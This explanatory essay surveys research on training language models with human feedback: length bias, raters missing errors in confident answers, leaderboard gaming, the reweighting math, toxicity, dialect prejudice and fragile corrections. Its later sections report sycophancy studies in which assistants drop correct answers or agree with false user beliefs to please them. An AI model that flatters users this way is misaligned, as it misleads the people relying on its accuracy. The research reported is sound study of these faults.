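Stiennon and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a formula that predicted each choice from which models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio between the summaries' lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero, to represent summaries of equal length, lowered the larger model's expected win rate against the Reddit users from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

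The correction may remove too much, because it subtracts all of the benefit of length. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and raters are right to value that.

A reward model may also favour length more than raters do. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the two versions. When the edit made the summary longer, both people and the larger reward model preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 66% of the time.

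These summaries were one or two sentences of plain text, limited to 48 tokens. The correction for length does not account for the headings, bullet points and bold type that chat assistants use, or for differences in tone.

### Are the preferred answers more accurate?

Ouyang and colleagues found some gains in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Both comparisons are with a base model, so they do not separate the effect of the raters' choices from that of the example answers.

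The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though raters clearly preferred its answers on customers' prompts. The two comparisons used different questions, but they show that a large gain in preference does not guarantee a gain in truthfulness.

Raters may also miss errors. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and a different group to rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt had a much smaller effect.

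In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
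| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers found errors in these answers at about eleven times the rate crowdworkers did, compared with about five times for answers with no instruction on style and less than twice for cautious answers.

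The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. They also designed the experiment, which might have affected their judgements. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Even so, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is too large for a few disputed answers to explain.

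Crowdworkers also tended to give more assertive answers higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68 between the assertiveness and quality ratings. The direction of cause is unclear, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. If tone does influence the quality marks, a reward model trained on such judgements would learn to reward confidence even when the facts do not justify it.

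Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar marks. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive at the same level of quality. The researchers called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Command's results do suggest that a model can earn good marks without sounding as assertive.

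The choice of comparisons also affects how well a reward model's scores reflect factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor compared the scores of their four reward models with experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The model trained on a mixture of disputed and undisputed comparisons had best predicted raters' choices, but its correlation with the experts' ratings of factual consistency was 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on undisputed comparisons. On relevance, meaning whether a summary selects the important content, the model trained on the mixture did better, at 0.74 against 0.51.

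A developer who picks the reward model that best predicts raters' choices could therefore get one that is worse at detecting factual errors. The training sets were small and covered only Reddit posts, so the pattern may not hold for larger, more varied ones.

### Are they more useful?

None of these studies measured whether people completed a task faster or better with a feedback-trained model. The closest evidence is judgements about whether an answer would serve its purpose. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. This put them in the position of a reader with only the summary and exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

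Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether answers met several practical requirements. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and more often kept to explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less". An answer that fails at either is usually of little use. But the prompts came from customers, and the raters had to guess what those customers wanted.

A rater's preference can be a poor guide to usefulness, because an incorrect answer can still be pleasant to read. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

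### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, collects preferences on a much larger scale, and had gathered about three million votes by early 2025. Anyone can submit a prompt, read two anonymous answers from different models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers advertise high positions on its leaderboard, so they have a strong incentive to build models whose answers its voters like.

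In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tested how much data from Chatbot Arena could help a model. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site's leaderboard. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Chatbot Arena and the rest from Cohere's collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each run used the same settings and number of training steps.

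They then used ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, to compare the three models with Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the answers in place of human voters. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
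| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed level or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had adapted to the leaderboard without becoming better in general. That is plausible, but the MMLU result is weak evidence for it. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, so a short round of fine-tuning might not change its MMLU score even if it made answers to real requests much better. ArenaHard's prompts come from real users, so doing better on them is a real improvement for people who ask similar things.

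The narrowness of that group is a stronger reason for caution. Many of the site's users are developers, and many of their prompts are puzzles or mathematics. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received through the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a developer with recent data from the site can train on some of next month's questions.

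Developers could also test several unpublished versions of a model and publish only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4. Suppose that a developer enters N identical models. Each measured score differs from the true score by a random error with standard deviation σ, and the highest of the N scores exceeds the true score by roughly

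σ · √(2 ln N)

With 3,000 votes per model, σ is about 6.3 points on the site's scale. The best of 50 identical models would appear about 18 points too strong, equivalent to winning 52.5% of comparisons instead of 50%. If the versions differ, the expected gain is larger, about 50 points for 20 versions in the researchers' simulation. Part of that gain is real, because the developer used the votes to find a version that voters prefer. Picking the top-scoring version is the best-of-n method applied to whole models, and it can favour lucky scores in the same way.

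### Human judgement or more practice?

Training on human feedback also means more training overall, on more prompts, and those prompts often resemble the ones in the test. Any of these differences could improve the model's answers even if the raters' choices added little.

InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised version may partly come from extra training on the kinds of request that customers make. Reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT on many more customer prompts, and the test prompts came from other customers of the same service.

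Another result from the same project shows how much the choice of training examples can matter. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred the supervised model, trained on 13,000 prompts, to each of these models in 70% to 73% of comparisons. That advantage is nearly as large as InstructGPT's over the supervised model, even though none of these three models had been trained on comparisons between answers.

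Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the prompts. The public collections consist mostly of tasks that a program can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The prompts may not explain the whole difference, because the answers also differed: contractors had written those for the supervised model.

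The leaderboard experiment supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues more than doubled the win rate using only supervised fine-tuning on examples from the right source, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

Stiennon and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of human judgement. They had one supervised model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post, then picked the best using different scores, so only the choice of score could affect the results. One score was ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The others came from reward models trained on human comparisons. Raters considerably preferred the summaries picked by the reward models, and selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a much smaller number of candidates. For short summaries, then, human comparisons were a better guide to quality than word overlap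 with human writing, and extra training of the summarizing model cannot explain the difference.

Stiennon and colleagues' raters spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries, but that experiment does not show whether this was the best use of their time. A fair test would have had them spend as long writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate, which the researchers considered too expensive. The same people might have improved the model just as much by writing summaries.

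## Which faults in the training data can human feedback correct?

A base model learns from text that contains insults, mistakes, prejudice and outdated facts, and it can reproduce all of them. Human feedback is applied after pretraining, so it can't stop the model from learning from that text, but it does change how likely the model is to give each answer. A short derivation shows by how much.

### How feedback changes an answer's probability

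Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. RLHF maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

E[r(y)] − β · E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Both averages are over answers from π, so they can go into a single average. The reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), which turns the objective into

−β · E[log(π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)))]

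The quantity π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) is an answer's starting probability with extra weight for its reward. Over all answers, these quantities do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Under π*, each answer has its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 100%.

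Suppose that a model can give three answers to a prompt, and that raters like the rarest one best.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| B | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Multiplying the starting probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, and dividing each result by their sum, 1.69, gives the percentages in the table. Halving β squares the multipliers, so C's rises to 403 and C becomes the most common answer.

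If the starting model gave answer C a probability of zero, no reward could raise it, because zero times any multiplier is still zero. Rafailov and colleagues, who use this formula to derive DPO, assume that every answer starts with a probability above zero. The formula also leaves the ratio between two answers' probabilities unchanged if the answers have the same reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the starting model is the prior and the rewards are new evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for a whole sequence of steps. This view helps separate two kinds of failure. The target π* may be wrong, because raters missed a fault or because the starting model could not produce anything better. Or the target may be right, but training may fail to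 reach it.

Real training only approximates the target, but some evidence suggests it comes close. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues noted that their account did not yet explain this. A short calculation gives one explanation. If the scores of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula raises the average score by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is then σ · √(2 · KL), which matches what Bai and colleagues found.

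### Faults that feedback can correct

Human feedback can correct a fault if raters notice it in the model's answers and the model already gives a better answer some of the time. Toxic wording, ignored instructions and obvious falsehoods often meet both conditions.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such a correction. They trained a model with about one billion parameters on ordinary web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they chose as a source of almost entirely toxic text. When 4chan supplied a tenth of the data, an automatic tool gave the model's output an average toxicity of 49.5 out of 100 on one set of prompts and 46.1 on another. Supervised fine-tuning lowered these scores to 37.6 and 25.8, and DPO lowered them to 27.5 and 13.0. The DPO comparisons came from a public dataset and were judged by another model, so the result is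 evidence about the training method more than about human raters.

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, which was trained with feedback from human raters, made up less information than GPT-3 and was slightly less toxic, but was no less biased. It still gave long, hedged answers to simple questions and overlooked false premises in users' requests. Raters could see these last two faults, so human feedback does not always correct even visible faults.

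Comparisons do have one advantage over example answers because, as Lambert points out, they also show the model which kinds of answer to avoid, while supervised fine-tuning provides only text to imitate. But Lambert adds that RLHF needs a strong starting point to be effective, which makes sense if it mostly selects among answers the model can already give.

### Knowledge the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how much a base model knew before they trained it further. They used questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S model in ten different prompts with worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which gave 170 answers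 per question.

The most probable answer was correct under every prompt for 24% of the questions, and under some prompts for 23%. For another 17%, only some of the random answers were correct. For the remaining 36%, all 170 answers were wrong, so the researchers classed these facts as unknown to the model.

The two middle groups, 40% of the questions, are like answer C in the example above because the model can produce the right answer but does not do so reliably. Further training can help. After fine-tuning on facts that the model sometimes got right, its accuracy on other facts of the same kind was 70%, compared with 60% after fine-tuning only on facts that it had always got right.

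The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than the others, and once it had learned them, it made more mistakes elsewhere. The table compares accuracy on new questions after 50 passes through the training data with accuracy at the best stopping point, which came after five to ten passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
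| Always right beforehand | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only in random answers | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model's accuracy fell to 56% even on questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places could also produce errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to state things for which it had no basis. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible mechanism from earlier work, in which newly learned names become more probable in contexts where they do not belong.

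These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a single model and leave open whether DPO would behave the same way. Supplying a missing fact through comparisons should be even harder. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 10,000 towns as someone's birthplace. Identifying the right one takes about 13 bits of information, and a comparison provides at most one bit. The rater would also have to know the answer, and could type it in a few seconds instead.

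Feedback can more easily teach a model to admit ignorance, because the model can already answer "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set in which the model didn't know half of the facts, replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The model trained on the original set answered every new question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. The model trained on the altered set answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Out of all the questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, which is 7 percentage points fewer correct answers and 35 points fewer wrong ones. When training continued for 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered didn't fall, while the original model's did.

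Raters may not reward a model that admits ignorance, since refusals lowered quality ratings the most in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. A developer who wants such admissions probably has to explicitly ask raters to reward them.

### Faults that raters do not see

Suppose a model is polite in half of its answers and gives a wrong date in 30% of both its polite and its impolite answers. Raters give polite answers two extra points and do not check dates. According to the formula with β = 1, training on this feedback raises the share of polite answers from 50% to 88% and leaves the share with a wrong date at 30%. If wrong dates had been more common in polite answers than in impolite ones, the feedback would have increased the share of answers with a wrong date.

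Some faults do not appear in any single answer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, so that only the dialect differed. These prompts did not mention race, but in a separate test the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans.

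To examine the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The table shows how favourable the most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Test | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

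The stated opinions became much more positive, but the associations with the dialect barely changed, and the small difference could easily be chance. Each model's average comes from only nine prompts, so a moderate improvement is still possible, but one as large as the improvement on direct questions would be very unlikely to produce these figures. The two models also differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

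Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people widely recognise open racism but often overlook prejudice against a dialect. Developers filter out open racism and collect comparisons that discourage it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat dialects equally.

The form of the comparisons also makes this prejudice hard to correct. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, but the prejudice appears only when answers to different people are compared. In one test, researchers asked models to convict or acquit a defendant on the basis of a single tweet. Across the models tested, most of which had not been trained on human feedback, the conviction rate was 69% for African American English and 62% for standard English. A rater who saw one of those verdicts could object to convicting anyone over a tweet, but could not see the difference in rates. To correct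 the prejudice through feedback, developers would have to show raters matched pairs of prompts and ask whether the model had treated both writers alike.

### Suppressed behaviour can return

The reweighting can also be reversed, so answers that feedback has made rare are still available to later training. In the three-answer example, training at β = 1 with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 raises answer C from 1% to 12%. A second round with rewards of 0, −1 and −3, starting from the new model, restores the original 70%, 29% and 1% exactly.

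Undoing such training can take much less data than the training did. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. A few negative or unsafe examples quickly weakened the positive or safe behaviour, and the decline slowed as the models approached their behaviour after pretraining. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models (across 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (across 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

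To explain this, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program that compresses all of its training data, giving priority to the largest dataset. They prove that if the pretraining data are k times as large as the fine-tuning data, a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with the smaller dataset as the weaker spring, which stretches more under the same force. The proof assumes that the data follow a certain statistical pattern, which the researchers have not checked.

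Another experiment, by Ji and colleagues, provides weaker support. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the output of earlier ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the error was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier version's output. But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier versions' output may be easier to predict.

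All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of preference training by Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO bypasses a model's mechanism for producing toxic text without removing it. A simple shift in the model's internal activity could bring the toxic text back. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can therefore undo some corrections, and ordinary further training may weaken them by accident.

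Desirable abilities can also disappear and return. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. Each question described an everyday situation and offered two reasonable actions. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side. The same happened with RLHF and DPO.

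In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which action matched the view described in the instruction. Outright refusal was much less common. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to identify the matching action. The models regained much of the lost ability and mostly kept their new default. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so the losses may be smaller in commercial models, whose training combines many goals.

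This result also shows a limitation of the formula, which treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so correcting its answers to one kind of question can change its answers to another.

### Correcting the data instead

Developers can also act earlier, by removing or labelling bad text before the model learns from it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of doing this, of which conditional training was the most successful. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the pretraining data, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text. The researchers then gave it the "good" marker when they wanted it to generate text.

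"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" describes training models with 124 million parameters to avoid toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, or badly formatted Python code. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score about 13-fold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. These models did about as well as conventionally pretrained models on tests of language ability, but were worse at writing working code.

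The researchers also tested whether the timing of feedback matters. For personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when they used conditional training throughout and 0.0018 when they used it only for the second half of the data. Using it only for the last tenth was worse still. Early feedback also helped against hostile prompts. After ten rounds of increasingly effective attacks, the model with feedback throughout leaked about as much personal information as the late-feedback model did after one.

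This is good evidence for using judgements during pretraining, but it does not show that the method beats RLHF. Models that received feedback late also received less of it, so the amount may matter as much as the timing. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. All the feedback came from automatic scorers rather than people, and the models were very small.

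Removing bad text from the training data is simpler. Korbak and colleagues found that this was effective at reducing unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method they tried. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a smaller loss of ability. After a filter removed the most toxic 9% of a large public dataset, measures of toxic output fell by 18% on average, and those of the model's ability to recognise toxic text fell by 1%.

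Li and colleagues argue that developers should sometimes keep toxic text in the training data. In their main experiment, they held the amount of ordinary web text constant, added different amounts of text from 4chan, and then tried to make each model less toxic. The table shows the toxicity scores after training, out of 100.

| Share of data from 4chan | Supervised fine-tuning, first prompt set | DPO, first prompt set | DPO, second prompt set |
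|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Before DPO, the model whose training data was 10% toxic was more toxic than the model trained on no toxic data, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on the first prompt set. After DPO, it was much less toxic than the other model. If one treats the scores as shares of toxic answers, DPO reduced the odds of a toxic answer by about 61% in the model trained on toxic data and 10% in the other.

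The formula would have reduced the odds equally given the same rewards and β. The difference probably comes from how well training could distinguish toxic answers from harmless ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing that concept disturbs the others. In support, they found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could identify toxic text slightly more accurately when pretraining had included 4chan.

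Filtering the pretraining data may still be better than human feedback for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

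The two results are compatible because they concern different faults. Insults consist of ordinary words, and a model that can recognise insults is easier to steer away from them. A laboratory procedure is specific knowledge that a model cannot easily reconstruct without having seen it. Li and colleagues tested their models with hostile prompts, not further fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether further fine-tuning would bring the toxic behaviour back, as it did in the experiments by Ji and colleagues. Without special steering, the hostile prompts succeeded about 80% of the time whether or not pretraining had included 4chan.

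### Can reweighting produce something new?

It would be easy to conclude that feedback can only polish what a model already does. In practice, however, language models give every possible piece of text some probability, so an answer's starting probability may be tiny but is never exactly zero. The formula can increase tiny probabilities enormously. For an answer with starting probability p to become as likely as all the others together, its reward must exceed theirs by

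β · ln((1 − p) / p)

With β at 0.1 and a probability of one in a million, that is about 1.4 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer such an answer about 80% of the time, a clear but not extreme preference.

In practice, very unlikely answers are hard to reinforce because the model must produce an answer before reinforcement learning can directly reward it. A Llama 2 training run produced at most about 200,000 answers. Even if all of them had answered the same prompt, an answer with a probability of one in a million would probably not have appeared.

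Repeated rounds make this easier. If developers measure the KL penalty in each round from the latest model, the multipliers compound. At β = 1, answer C rises from 1% to 12% after one round, 59% after two and 99% after four. Two rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one at β = 0.5. (Selecting model outputs as training data for later models can compound in a similar way.) Each round also makes raters more likely to see answers that were once too rare to appear. But if developers always measure the penalty from the original model, repeating the same round adds nothing.

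A rare answer may also consist of common steps. Suppose that a solution needs 20 steps, and that the model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 12% of the time, even though it has learned no new step. This kind of training can't help the model recall an obscure birthplace, because practice on other people's birthplaces gives no clue to this one.

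Researchers have disagreed over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem in mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt, but the base models solved more when they had enough attempts. The researchers concluded that training had mostly increased the likelihood of solutions the base models could already produce. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the latest version of the model being trained. Their model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

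Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that fails a thousand times might still succeed once in ten thousand attempts, so repeated failure does not prove that it can't produce the solution. But a success rate that low is hardly more useful than zero to a user who needs an answer today.

Both studies used verifiable rewards, so their results do not transfer directly to human feedback. A program can check a huge number of attempts and reward the one that works, even if no person would have thought it promising. A reward model can also score many answers, but its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those that raters compared. Human feedback is therefore least reliable for the rare, unfamiliar answers that a model would have to learn to produce often to gain a new ability.

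## What new errors does human feedback introduce?

Human feedback teaches a model whatever makes people choose one answer over another. People sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them or sounds convincing, and training then reinforces agreement and persuasion as well as accuracy. This can introduce faults that the model did not have after pretraining, and it can make minor faults common.

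### Agreement instead of accuracy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, one assistant's accuracy fell by 27%.

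To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which matched the user's views, then used these features to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

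In another test, which used 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Hired raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, but they could not check the facts online.

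The 95% figure overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the plain corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096. The effect of training was mixed. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, while reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work the users liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

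### Where sycophancy enters training

If base models are already sycophantic, human feedback may be failing to remove sycophancy rather than introducing it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 models from five families, including base models and versions from later stages of training. They found two behaviours with different origins.

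The first behavior is deference to a claim in the prompt. Researchers added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards B. Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. A model can learn this from ordinary text, where experts are right more often than strangers.

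The second error is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason or an alternative. This error comes from post-training, since base models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

However, the problem appeared before any training on comparisons. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in most often, and DPO reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. The example answers used in fine-tuning may have taught the models to apologise and change their answers. Most of Tülu 3's examples came from other models, so Tülu 3 may also have copied behaviour that those models learned from human feedback. All the main tests used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning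 first.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on comparisons makes sycophancy worse. Their argument starts from the reweighting formula, with its multiplier of e^(r/β) for each answer. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and suppose that the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

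p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Subtracting p gives the change:

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees, so training has the most effect on beliefs that the model sometimes agrees with and sometimes corrects.

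When β is large, e^(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, so training raises the share of whichever group has the higher average reward. When β is small, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Nine tenths of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and one tenth have a reward of 3, while every correction has a reward of 1. Corrections have the higher average, and at β = 2 training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%. At β = 0.5 it raises that share to 85%, because the rare answers with a reward of 3 gain so much weight.

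Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show which kind raters prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' rewards. Averaging these log-odds over all the mixed pairs gives the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the average favours agreement, weak training will make the model more sycophantic.

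This average can differ from a count of wins. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, and the correction 99% of the time in the remaining tenth. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly below zero because the strong preference in a tenth of the pairs outweighs the mild preference in the rest. If the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit the raters' choices, the conclusion is certain only if the bias exceeds a margin that depends on the reward model's error.

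A small bias in raters' choices can greatly increase how often a model agrees with users. Suppose that when only one of two answers agrees with the user, raters choose it 56% of the time, which is about as strong as the largest bias Sharma and colleagues measured for any feature. The reward gap is then only 0.24 points. If the model agrees with the user 30% of the time before training, the formula gives a rate after training of 35% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 0.1. Balancing the political or factual views in the prompts would not help, since raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue.

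Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example, λ is 0.24 points and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the result is the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that RLHF would have produced without the penalty. Since a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

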